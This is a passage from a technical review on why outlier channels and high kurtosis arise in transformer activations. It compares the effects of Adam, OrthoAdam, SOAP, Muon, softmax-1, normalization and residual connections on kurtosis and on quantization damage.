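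In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest entry in a token's activation vector averaged between 130 and 180. For 2,048 roughly Gaussian channels, this implies a standard deviation of about 35 to 50. Nearly every channel would count as an outlier by the threshold of 6 that Dettmers and colleagues used, although none stands out from the rest.

### Softmax-1 and the first token

The results so far all depend on softmax-1. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer, gives every visible token a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. If no token is relevant, the head must still put its weight somewhere. It often chooses the first token, the only one that every later token can see. Softmax-1 removes the obligation by adding 1 to the denominator:

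$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If three tokens all have a score of −5, softmax gives each a weight of one third. Softmax-1 gives each less than 0.01, so the head's output is close to zero. The first token received 46% of all attention in a GPT-2 model trained with softmax, and 4% in an otherwise identical model trained with softmax-1.

Kaul and colleagues tested softmax-1 and OrthoAdam separately and together, and reported the first token apart from the rest. These are their kurtosis values for a GPT-2 model and a Llama-2-style model, both with about 130 million parameters and the single-scale RMSNorm:

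| Softmax | Optimizer | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 removes most of the first token's extra kurtosis but doesn't lower kurtosis in later tokens. OrthoAdam mainly lowers it in later tokens. Kaul and colleagues concluded that attention to the first token and outlier channels are unrelated phenomena that need separate remedies. Their Llama results don't fit that conclusion. OrthoAdam alone had no visible effect on either group of tokens, but adding it to softmax-1 lowered the later tokens' kurtosis from 181 to 7. If the two phenomena were unrelated, OrthoAdam should have lowered the later tokens' kurtosis with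 either softmax.

### The rows that complicate the story

Three more runs from the 40,000-step comparison limit what we can blame on Adam. All three used OrthoAdam:

| Softmax | Normalization | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | RMSNorm, single scale | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| Softmax-1 | RMSNorm, one scale per channel | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| Softmax-1 | LayerNorm | 26.6 | 188.4 |

The first row probably reflects mostly the first token. In the longer run with the same settings, all tokens but one have a kurtosis of about 20, so a plain average over a 256-token text would be only about 22.

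The result is still puzzling because softmax works on token scores, which attention computes from the stream through matrices, so it cannot favour any particular channel. It could make the first token's vector very large, but under OrthoAdam that vector should point in a random direction and have a kurtosis near 3, whatever its length. Instead, the first token's kurtosis reached 446, when the maximum for 768 channels is 766. A single channel with about three quarters of the vector's squared length would produce that value. Something in these runs still strongly favoured the native axes, and neither softmax nor Adam's arithmetic in those axes can account for it. One simple explanation would be that OrthoAdam left some parameters unmixed across channels, and another would be rounding.

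The row is also hard to reconcile with the independent-rotations experiment of Elhage and colleagues, in which the stored stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 without softmax-1. They averaged over tokens, so one token with a kurtosis of 446 in a sequence of 1,024 would raise the average by only about 0.4. But averaging doesn't explain why the kurtosis of later tokens in Kaul and colleagues' model stayed at 20, or at 170 in the Llama version.

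The high kurtosis with per-channel scales is easier to understand, because such scales privilege the native axes with any optimizer. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can appear without these scales if Adam works in the native axes. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that outliers can also appear when Adam works in random axes, as in OrthoAdam, if the scales are present. With one scale per channel, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 381, compared with 230 for Adam.

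### What "Adam causes it" can mean

*S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make models easier to compress, treats the evidence as settled and calls the size of outliers a "preventable" artifact of AdamW, the commonly used version of Adam. The 2024 experiments support the claim that large outliers can be prevented, at least in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they don't show that removing Adam's preference for the native axes is enough by itself to prevent them.

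The claim that Adam's dependence on the native axes accounts for nearly all of the excess kurtosis is defensible when nothing else in the model favours those axes and attention heads can ignore every token. Most current language models don't meet these conditions because they have per-channel scales, so both Adam and the scales could contribute. The experiments of 2024 do not show how much each does.

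Kaul and colleagues' SGD models all use softmax-1 and the single scale, so we can't tell from them whether per-channel scales produce outliers under SGD as they do under OrthoAdam. Caples and Neuhaus's SGD model has a kurtosis like a Gaussian's, which is some evidence that an optimizer without preferred axes can be enough to prevent outliers in a small model. However, the activations they use to illustrate the growth of outliers come from the last token of a short sentence, and in Kaul and colleagues' models softmax-1 matters most at the first token.

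Both groups reproduced the outliers in small models before removing them, so the small scale of the experiments is a weaker objection than it looks. A more serious gap is that the optimizer comparison gives one value for each setting, without repeated runs from different random seeds. The difference between 140 and 3 is probably too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but I would put less weight on smaller differences, such as that between Adam and RMSProp.

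An optimizer that adapts its step size without treating channels separately would also help. Singh studies one called scalar-Adam, which divides the whole update by a single number based on the average squared gradient. It keeps momentum but has no preferred axes. If a transformer trained with scalar-Adam had outlier channels, Adam's dependence on the axes could not be their main cause.

Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to every denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* shows that when gradients are far below epsilon, the denominators are nearly equal and Adam's steps no longer depend on the axes. Raising epsilon therefore weakens this dependence and moves Adam gradually towards SGD with momentum.

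### How rotation changes what Adam learns

Later work has examined Adam under rotation more directly, usually without measuring outliers. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair started out computing the same function, but in one of them a random rotation had changed the axes used inside each attention head. An optimizer whose updates don't depend on the axes should keep both models computing the same function, apart from rounding error. To measure the effect of rounding, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

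The rotated pair stayed as close together as the perturbed pair under SGD, but under Adam it separated at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as the perturbed pair. By the end of training with Adam, the rotated pair's matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56% of their size. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore leads equivalent models to different solutions.

Such a difference can also affect how well a model performs. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied a two-layer network that learns to separate one cluster of points in the plane from two others. The best boundary is bent. When the clusters were lined up with the axes, Adam learned a bent boundary and gradient descent learned a straight one. After the data were rotated by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight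 boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. They proved a version of this result for sign descent, a simplification of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Choosing new axes from the gradients restored the bent boundary.

For language models, how much a rotation harms training with Adam depends on which weights it mixes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse when a random rotation mixed weights from all over the network. Maes and colleagues use the same rotate, step and rotate-back procedure as OrthoAdam. In their experiments, rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did no harm and even helped GPT-2 slightly. Axes computed from each layer's gradient and updated every 200 steps gave faster training than the native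 axes. Random rotations within each layer, the closest match to OrthoAdam's, slowed training, though less than a global rotation did, so it is a little surprising that OrthoAdam left perplexity almost unchanged.

Maes and colleagues also found that a global rotation made Adam's running averages of squared gradients more alike, so Adam rescaled the weights more evenly. They tested three mathematical assumptions that theorists use to explain Adam's success, and none fully accounted for its behaviour under rotation. One of them is a bound on the largest gradient entry. A global rotation shrank this bound about sixtyfold, which should have helped, yet training became slower.

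### How might a channel grow?

Kaul and colleagues proposed that a few channels become enormous because they happen to receive small gradients. Adam divides by the size of those gradients, so it takes disproportionately large steps in the weights that write to these channels, especially early in training. The weights grow, and so do the activations. As evidence, they compared the channels of a trained GPT-2 model layer by layer. The channels with unusually large MLP output weights also had unusually small averages of squared gradients. In a model trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, both quantities were much more even across channels.

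The correlation is real, but it could also run the other way. A transformer layer normalizes the stream before reading it, and normalization makes a dominant channel's gradient small. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalized value of channel $i$, the gradient with respect to the channel itself, under RMSNorm with a scale of 1, is

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(g_i - x_i\,\frac{\sum_j g_j x_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right).$$

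When channel $i$ holds nearly all of the vector's length, the second term nearly cancels the first. Making the channel larger then barely changes the normalized vector, and so barely changes the loss. Small gradients are therefore an expected result of a large channel as well as a possible cause of it. Measurements from before the channel grew could separate the two, which measurements at the end of training can't do.

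McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed large channels through training. They studied massive activations, the extreme values that appear at a few token positions, and asked what keeps the responsible weights from shrinking under weight decay. Let $w$ be the weights that write to a channel and $g_w$ their gradient. The loss pushes these weights to grow at the fractional rate

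$$G=\frac{-\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

and the channel grows if $G$ exceeds the weight-decay coefficient. In Pythia-410m, a public language model, that coefficient is 0.01. The raw value of $G$ for the large channels was only about 0.0001, far too small to sustain them. After Adam's rescaling it was above 0.01, while for randomly chosen channels it was close to zero. Their account predicts that the peak size of a massive activation should fall roughly as the square root of the decay coefficient rises, and their training runs agreed.

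This is the best evidence so far on how Adam maintains large channels. It also helps explain the SGD result, since the weights behind these channels would shrink at the same decay coefficient without Adam's rescaling. But the measurement compares large channels only with other channels. Explaining why growth follows an axis would also require comparing them with directions that mix many channels, because a large component in such a direction might receive a similar boost.

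It is also unexplained why particular channels become the largest. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no channel in common among their three largest. In one of them, the channels that ended up largest were already ahead of the rest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Other channels were large at first and later collapsed, and the rescaled value of $G$ did not distinguish them from the channels that ended up largest.

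Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*, find smaller outliers with SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam-like scaling in axes computed from the gradients. They argue on theoretical grounds that this happens because SOAP spreads updates across feature dimensions. The explanation fits the OrthoAdam results, but they developed it for image compression. For language models, the link between Adam's axes and outliers is much better established than how a single channel comes to dominate.

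## Normalization, residual connections and optimizer settings, 2024 to 2026

Some of Kaul et al.'s models still had a kurtosis in the hundreds when Adam worked in random axes, so something besides the optimizer must matter. He et al. (2024) looked for other causes by varying the architecture and training settings of language models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters.

The goal was models that still work in 8-bit arithmetic, which handles activations poorly when a few channels are much larger than the rest. The kurtosis of channel sizes, $K_s$, measures this imbalance for any architecture. It ignores the overall scale of the activations because only relative sizes matter here. $K_s$ averages over tokens before it compares channels, which also leads to an exact equation relating outlier channels to the similarity of the tokens.

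### Similar tokens make room for large channels

Let $X$ be the activation matrix, with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, and rescale it so that its squared entries average 1. The Gram matrix $F = X^\top X$ compares channels: its entry $F_{ij}$ multiplies channels $i$ and $j$ token by token and adds up the products. The Gram matrix $G = XX^\top$ compares tokens, and its entry $G_{tu}$ is the inner product of the vectors of tokens $t$ and $u$. The derivation has three steps:

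1. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix times itself.
2. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves its trace unchanged, so $\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X X^\top X) = \mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)$. The squared entries of $F$ and $G$ therefore have the same sum.
3. The diagonal entry $F_{jj}$ is $n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the size of channel $j$. The squared sizes average 1, so $K_s$ is simply the mean of $s_j^4$, and the squared diagonal entries of $F$ add up to $n^2 d\,K_s$.

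Putting these together gives

$$n^2 d\,K_s+\sum_{i\neq j}F_{ij}^2=\sum_{t,u}G_{tu}^2.$$

If all tokens have the same length, dividing by $n^2d$ makes the equation easier to read:

$$K_s+\frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{i\neq j}F_{ij}^2=d\times(\text{mean squared cosine between tokens}).$$

The second term on the left can't be negative, so $K_s$ can't exceed the right-hand side, which is $d/n$ when the tokens are all orthogonal and $d$ when they all point the same way. In a stream of 1,280 channels, $K_s$ can be at most 12.8 if the mean squared cosine is 0.01, and at most about 819 if the cosines are typically 0.8.

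As tokens become alike, the left-hand side has to grow, and He and colleagues argue that this tends to raise kurtosis. They also explain that this is not a proof, because the correlations between channels could account for all of the growth. Suppose every token has the same vector. If its entries are all +1 or −1, $K_s$ is 1 and the correlations account for the remaining $d-1$. If it has a single nonzero entry, $K_s$ is $d$ and the correlations are zero. A rotation turns one case into the other without changing any cosine, so the equation can't explain why large components lie on axes.

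He et al. prove that, in the special case where channels are independent and Gaussian and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$, $K_s$ approaches $1+2\rho^2$ as the number of tokens grows. A random rotation would give roughly the same value, so similar tokens can produce a $K_s$ of up to about 3 without any alignment to the axes. Values in the hundreds require something that favours single channels.

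In a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 2,048 channels, trained with AdamW, $K_s$ peaked above 1,000 in the layer where it was highest. Tokens were also most similar in that layer, and their average cosine peaked above 0.8 at about the same point in training. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because a $K_s$ of 1,000 in 2,048 channels requires a mean squared cosine of at least about 0.49. Outlier channels could also cause the similarity rather than result from it. A channel that has the value 50 for every token, among 1,279 channels of unrelated unit noise, gives any two tokens a cosine of about 0.66, regardless of what produced that channel.

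### Changing and removing normalization

He and colleagues trained small models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm or a version of RMSNorm that has no learned parameters. They also moved the normalization from the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads (Pre-Norm) to the residual stream itself (Post-Norm). Outliers appeared in every variant, and the version without learned parameters had the highest kurtosis in the layer they highlight. This agrees with the single-scale test by Elhage and colleagues, who had concluded that normalization was not the cause.

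He and colleagues drew a different conclusion after removing the normalization layers altogether. A transformer usually trains badly without them, so their Outlier Protected block replaces what the layers contribute to training:

- It multiplies each layer's output by a small factor $\beta$, of the order of $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$, before adding it to the stream.
- It normalizes the queries and keys, the vectors from which an attention head computes its scores. This is called QK-Norm. It keeps the scores from growing so large that each token attends to only one other token, which makes training unstable.
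- Optionally, it rescales the input to each MLP's nonlinear function.

The Outlier Protected block predicted text as well as the standard design with LayerNorm before each layer (Pre-LN). Both had a perplexity of 13.9 at 1.2 billion parameters, and at 100 million the block scored 18.9 and Pre-LN 19.1. The block's $K_s$ at 1.2 billion parameters never rose much above 20. He and colleagues describe the reduction as up to four orders of magnitude. That can't be literally true of $K_s$, which must lie between 1 and 2,048 when there are 2,048 channels, but it would make sense for $K_s - 1$. At 7 billion parameters, after 6 billion tokens, the Pre-Norm model's $K_s$ exceeded 600 averaged over layers, while the Outlier Protected model's peaked below 10 with a matching loss.

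It is less clear that removing normalization causes the drop in kurtosis. He et al. changed the block one piece at a time in a 130-million-parameter model and trained each version from three random seeds. The table gives the peak $K_s$ at the input to the second block, and the root-mean-square cosine between tokens.

| Normalization before | Outputs scaled down | QK-Norm | Peak $K_s$ | Token similarity |
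|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | No | No | 132 ± 21 | 0.72 |
| Attention and MLP | Yes | No | 46 ± 14 | 0.47 |
| Attention and MLP | Yes | Yes | 13 ± 10 | 0.24 |
| Queries and keys only | Yes | No | 64 ± 50 | 0.37 |
| Nothing (Outlier Protected) | Yes | Yes | 4.3 ± 1.5 | 0.17 |

In this small model, scaling down the outputs and adding QK-Norm lowered $K_s$ more than removing normalization did. Those two changes lowered it from 132 to 13 with all the usual normalization still in place. Removing that normalization then lowered it to 4.3, a modest further change given the spread between seeds. Without QK-Norm, removing most of the normalization left $K_s$ at 64.

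Separate evidence suggests that normalization contributes. When He et al. put a single LayerNorm back at the end of the 1.2-billion-parameter Outlier Protected model, both kurtosis and token similarity rose in the last few blocks before it and hardly changed in the earlier ones.

QK-Norm acts inside the attention heads, not directly on the residual stream's channels, so its effect on them is surprising. He et al. offer a plausible explanation. If all tokens attend to the same token, they all receive the same output, which makes their vectors more alike. This may also be why softmax-1, which lets a head ignore every token, lowered kurtosis in Kaul et al.'s models. However, this explains only how tokens become similar, not what determines the choice of axis.

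*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) suggests that removing normalization can harm a model, because the model uses outliers to rescale its activations. If 1,279 channels hold values of size 1 and one channel holds 100, the vector's root-mean-square size is about 3, so normalization shrinks the ordinary channels to a third of their size. A model can therefore turn down a layer's input by enlarging one channel. Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh, a function that acts on each entry separately, greatly reduced the outliers but made training less stable and the final model worse. Clipping the outliers also did harm and sometimes made training diverge. Adding a learned vector of scales before the normalization removed the large values from the residual stream without harming the model, which could then amplify a channel after reading it from the stream.

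These results are consistent with the good performance of the Outlier Protected block, which keeps some normalization inside its attention heads. They suggest that a model needs some way to rescale its inputs, and that outliers are only one way to do it. Dynamic Tanh also fits the pattern Ogden found in ResNets. It is an elementwise function, so unlike RMSNorm without learned scales, it depends on the native axes, yet it gave smaller outliers.

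### Learning rate, epsilon and rotated optimizers

Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced $K_s$ in the 130-million-parameter models without slowing their training. Raising Adam's epsilon, which makes Adam behave more like SGD, had the same effect. Every increase in epsilon between $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$ lowered $K_s$. At 7 billion parameters, however, an epsilon of $10^{-5}$ brought the Pre-Norm model's peak $K_s$ below 10 but slowed its training considerably.

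To see why step size matters, He and colleagues split the effect of each training step on the channels' mean fourth power into parts. One part is proportional to the learning rate and can be positive or negative, while another is proportional to the learning rate squared and is always positive. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps leaves the total of the proportional part about the same but halves the total of the squared part. In models trained without momentum, the squared part drove the growth, and a lower learning rate, a larger epsilon and SOAP all reduced it. With momentum, which ordinary training uses, the proportional part dominated, so the squared part does not fully explain why step size matters.

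SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo gave the clearest result. For each weight matrix, SOAP keeps running averages of $gg^\top$ and $g^\top g$, where $g$ is the matrix of gradients, and uses their principal directions as axes. It then applies Adam in those axes, as OrthoAdam does in random ones, but keeps updating its axes to follow the gradients. He and colleagues compared AdamW with SOAP, and AdaFactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam) with a rotated version that closely resembles Shampoo. Both rotated optimizers gave much lower kurtosis than their unrotated counterparts, even with the Pre-Norm architecture, and they also learned faster per step, so poor training can't explain the lower kurtosis.

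Tokens were more alike under the rotated optimizers than under the ordinary ones, yet $K_s$ was lower, because correlations between channels accounted for nearly all of the left-hand side of the equation. Similar tokens therefore go with high kurtosis only under optimizers that work in the native axes. The simplest reading is that the architecture affects how large the shared component of the tokens becomes, while the optimizer affects whether that component is concentrated in a few channels or spread over many. He et al. likewise attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between Pre-Norm layers and diagonal optimizers. *S2D* cites their work as evidence that Adam's adaptive steps cause outliers, but they found that Pre-Norm layers also contribute.

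He and colleagues also compared Adam with SGD on small-image classification, which a six-layer residual MLP learned about equally fast with either optimizer. Adam gave higher kurtosis than SGD with or without normalization, and normalization raised kurtosis under either optimizer. Even with Adam, kurtosis peaked at only about 40 in any layer, in a residual stream of 1,024 channels. In an image transformer, kurtosis averaged over layers peaked at about 20 and then fell during training, ending below that of the Outlier Protected version. Language models with similar architectures reach far higher values, so the data or the task must matter too.

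### Does kurtosis predict quantization damage?

Measuring kurtosis is useful in practice because it should identify models that rounding will harm. He and colleagues tested this on 15 versions of OPT-125m, a small language model with 768 channels. They combined five training setups with three architectures: Pre-LN, the Outlier Protected block, and gated attention, an earlier design intended to reduce outliers. Each table cell gives $K_s$ averaged over layers, followed by the perplexity after converting weights and activations to 8 bits. Before conversion, every version had a perplexity between 14.6 and 16.0.

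| Training setup | Pre-LN | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 / 63.4 | 4.5 / 16.2 | 3.6 / 16.0 |
| No dropout | 46.7 / 105.9 | 28.8 / 18.7 | 7.1 / 15.8 |
| Also a higher learning rate | 61.4 / 59.0 | 28.8 / 17.0 | 12.0 / 15.6 |
| Also a larger epsilon | 43.6 / 216.2 | 16.0 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 15.6 |
| SOAP instead, with the small epsilon | 5.1 / 16.4 | 16.7 / 15.6 | 1.2 / 14.9 |

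Kurtosis is a fairly good indicator of which versions tolerate 8-bit quantization. Perplexity rose by less than 2 points in all the versions with $K_s$ below 20, and all those above 40 were severely degraded. With Pre-LN, replacing AdamW at the larger epsilon with SOAP lowered $K_s$ from 43.6 to 5.1 and the 8-bit perplexity from 216 to 16.4. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between $K_s$ and the increase in perplexity is about 0.89.

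Among the bad configurations, kurtosis is a poor guide to perplexity. The version with $K_s$ at 43.6 had a perplexity of 216, while the one at 61.4 had a perplexity of 59. Raising epsilon had lowered the kurtosis but made the 8-bit model worse. Some of this is noise, because the perplexity of 216 has a standard deviation of 87 over three random choices of the data used to set the rounding ranges. But kurtosis also fails in the middle of the range, where gated attention at 28.8 lost 2 to 4 points and Pre-LN at 25.6 lost 47. An average over layers may hide one very bad layer, and $K_s$ does not measure how much the model depends on the small values that rounding destroys.

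The link is weaker still in image compression, where Zhang and Zhu measured the same statistic in four neural networks trained with Adam and with SOAP. The last column shows the extra data the 8-bit network needs for the same image quality.

| Network | $K_s$, Adam | $K_s$, SOAP | Extra data, Adam to SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIC | 65.0 | 4.3 | 7.7% to 6.0% |
| TCM | 12.3 | 1.1 | 7.8% to 5.7% |
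| LALIC | 108.5 | 32.3 | 8.1% to 6.0% |
| DCAE | 23.0 | 1.6 | 9.0% to 7.0% |

SOAP lowered kurtosis in all four models, so its effect isn't confined to language models. But the penalty fell by about 2 percentage points whether kurtosis fell threefold or fifteenfold. ELIC and LALIC had the same penalty when trained with SOAP, even though LALIC's kurtosis was more than seven times as high. The quantization method probably explains much of why the penalty didn't track kurtosis. Zhang and Zhu set a separate range for each channel, so a large channel doesn't make the rounding coarser in the others, and $K_s$ measures the kind of imbalance that separate ranges remove. They also measured activations in only one randomly chosen layer.

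### Removing the residual connections

Ji and colleagues questioned the residual connection, a more basic part of the architecture that adds each layer's input to its output. In a residual-free transformer, each layer's output replaces its input.

Ji and colleagues also compare in theory how the two designs affect excess kurtosis. Suppose a layer's inputs are independent, with mean 0, equal variance and the same excess kurtosis $\gamma$. By their mixing rule, an output that mixes all $d$ inputs about equally has an excess kurtosis of only about $\gamma/d$. With a residual connection, the output also contains its channel's old value, undiluted. They prove that the excess kurtosis then stays of the same order as $\gamma$, also assuming Gaussian weights that are independent of the activations.

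Trained networks break these assumptions, because normalization makes the channels depend on one another and training makes the weights depend on the activations. The theory also explains less than it seems to. For a wide layer, their exact formula for the residual case reduces to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1+m)^2},$$

where $m$ is the mean squared output of the nonlinear function. For ReLU with symmetric inputs of variance 1, $m$ is one half, so a single addition leaves 44% of the excess kurtosis. That is far more than the 0.1% that equal mixing leaves in 768 channels, but it is still a decrease. The formula shows why a residual stream can hold on to outliers for longer, but not why they grow. Growth requires layers that keep writing to the same channels, which the independence assumption excludes.

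Elhage and colleagues' independent-rotations experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Large outliers nearly vanished when the layers no longer shared axes. Layers in a network without residual connections don't share axes either, because one could rotate the vector between any two layers and compensate by adjusting only the neighbouring weights.

Transformers without residual connections are hard to train. Ji and colleagues needed orthogonal initial weights, attention scores rescaled according to depth, and KL Shampoo, a variant of the Shampoo optimizer. They trained models with 194 million parameters, 24 layers and 768 channels on 13 billion tokens, then measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 0.35.

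| Model | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit accuracy | 8-bit activations | 6-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, AdamW | 23,142 | 0.449 | 0.369 | 0.380 |
| Residual, KL Shampoo | 186 | 0.452 | 0.402 | 0.348 |
| The same, orthogonal start | 114 | 0.449 | 0.438 | 0.353 |
| The same, rescaled attention | 115 | 0.446 | 0.415 | 0.350 |
| Residual-free, same recipe | 0.01 | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

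(Weights have 8 bits in the last two columns. The accuracies in the bottom row come from a run at half the learning rate.)

The bottom two rows give the fairest comparison of kurtosis because those two runs differed only in the residual connections. Removing them lowered excess kurtosis from 115 to 0.01. Changing the optimizer also lowered it, from 23,142 to 186. No residual-free model trained properly with AdamW. The best attempt had only reached a loss of 6.48 by step 20,000, compared with 2.67 for the full recipe, so the experiment can't show whether Adam would produce outliers without a residual stream.

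These values can't be compared with those of He and colleagues. Kurtosis across 768 channels can't exceed 766, so a value of 23,142 must come from pooling the entries or from following channels over many tokens. Without a rotated baseline, we can't tell how much of that value comes from alignment with the axes and how much comes from a few tokens with very long vectors.

Removing the residual connections lowered full-precision accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points and helped quantized accuracy mainly at 6 bits, where every residual model was close to chance. At 8 bits, the residual model with orthogonal initialization was slightly more accurate than the residual-free one, 0.438 against 0.429, despite an excess kurtosis of 114. Rescaling the attention lowered that model's 8-bit accuracy to 0.415 but left its kurtosis almost unchanged, so kurtosis is again at best a rough guide to accuracy after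 quantization.

At 730 million parameters, the difference at 8 bits was much larger. The residual model fell from 0.484 to 0.362, while the residual-free model went from 0.457 to 0.456. With 6-bit activations, both fell to about 0.35. Ji and colleagues trained each model once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The recipe also trained slowly, at 1.7 steps per second, against 4.8 for the residual model with AdamW. Most of the slowdown comes from KL Shampoo, since the residual model was just as slow with it.

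In designs between these extremes, each layer reads a learned weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. If $m$ such outputs were independent and equally weighted, averaging would divide their excess kurtosis by $m$, a much weaker effect than mixing hundreds of channels. Ji and colleagues measured three public models with about 0.6 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern. At the third layer's attention input, excess kurtosis was 192 in the standard model, 1.3 in the one that averages over all earlier layers and 227 in the one that averages over blocks of layers. At the twelfth layer, the values were 69, 130 and 68. The models differed in training as well as design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

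## Muon and low-precision training, 2025 to 2026

SOAP and Shampoo lower kurtosis, but they take a lot of compute to run. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured Shampoo's training speed at 75.5% of Adam's, while Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, reached 97.9%. Some of the largest training runs have since used Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Muon's updates don't depend on the axes, so one might expect these models to have no outlier channels.

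### Muon's update

For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average $G$ of recent gradients, as SGD with momentum does. This average can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with 1 and steps along $UV^\top$. If $G$ is square and has no zero singular values, $UV^\top$ is the orthogonal matrix nearest to it. Adam and Muon both enlarge the small parts of a gradient relative to the large ones, Adam entry by entry and Muon along directions taken from the gradient itself.

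Suppose we rotate the residual stream by $R$. For a matrix that writes to the stream, the gradient becomes $RG = (RU)\Sigma V^\top$, and Muon's step becomes $RUV^\top$, which is the old step rotated by $R$. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the same argument works with $R^\top$ on the right.

A two-by-two example shows how this differs from Adam:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad RG=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&-0.8\\2.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

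In the original axes, both optimizers step along the identity matrix, up to scale. In the rotated axes, Muon steps along $R$, which becomes the identity again when we rotate it back. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of the entries, and rotating it back gives

$$R^\top\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a different step.

Calculating singular values at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with Newton–Schulz iteration, which rescales $G$ and then repeats a simple operation a few times. The classic version is $X \mapsto \tfrac32 X-\tfrac12 XX^\top X$, and Muon uses a longer polynomial of the same kind. Replacing $X$ by $RX$ turns $XX^\top X$ into $RXX^\top X$, so each repetition commutes with the rotation. Singh points out that the symmetry therefore holds exactly for the approximation as well as for the ideal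 update. In Singh's experiments with pairs of small transformers, rotated pairs eventually drifted apart under Muon, but only about as far as pairs that differed by a tiny perturbation.

Developers usually apply Muon only to the matrices inside the layers. They use AdamW for the embedding matrix (which holds each token's initial vector), the output matrix and the normalization scales, and these exceptions matter a great deal.

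### Six versions of one model

Park and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens. Besides changing the optimizer, they tried two changes to the architecture. One was an RMSNorm with a single learned scale, much like the one in Elhage and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The other was an embedding projection, which adds a learned square matrix between the embeddings and the first layer, and another before the output matrix. Both matrices start out orthogonal and can be merged into the neighbouring matrices after training.

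The table's 4-bit columns give perplexity after rounding the weights, the activations and the stored attention keys and values to 4 bits. For the last column, Park and colleagues also applied a Hadamard rotation to the neurons inside each MLP before rounding.

| Optimizer | Scales | Projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit, neurons rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Per channel | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
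| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Per channel | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Muon throughout | Per channel | No | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 | 24.8 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Per channel | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 | 22.3 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Single | No | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 | 34.1 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Single | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

Using Muon in the usual way, with Adam on the embeddings, lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon on the embeddings too lowered excess kurtosis to 361. Adam can therefore cause much of the excess kurtosis through the embeddings alone, which fits Ogden's finding that kurtosis in GPT-2 is already high before the first layer. If the initial vectors have large components on single channels, later layers can build on those components even if their own optimizer has no preferred axes.

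The remaining excess kurtosis of 361 probably comes from the per-channel scales, since replacing them with a single scale reduced it to 67. Kaul and colleagues also measured a kurtosis in the hundreds when they kept such scales and made Adam work in random axes. Adding the projection removed the rest of the excess, probably in much the same way as the built-in rotations of Elhage and colleagues. Adam can still favour the axes of the embedding matrix, but the projection maps each one to a mixture of many channels before the first layer.

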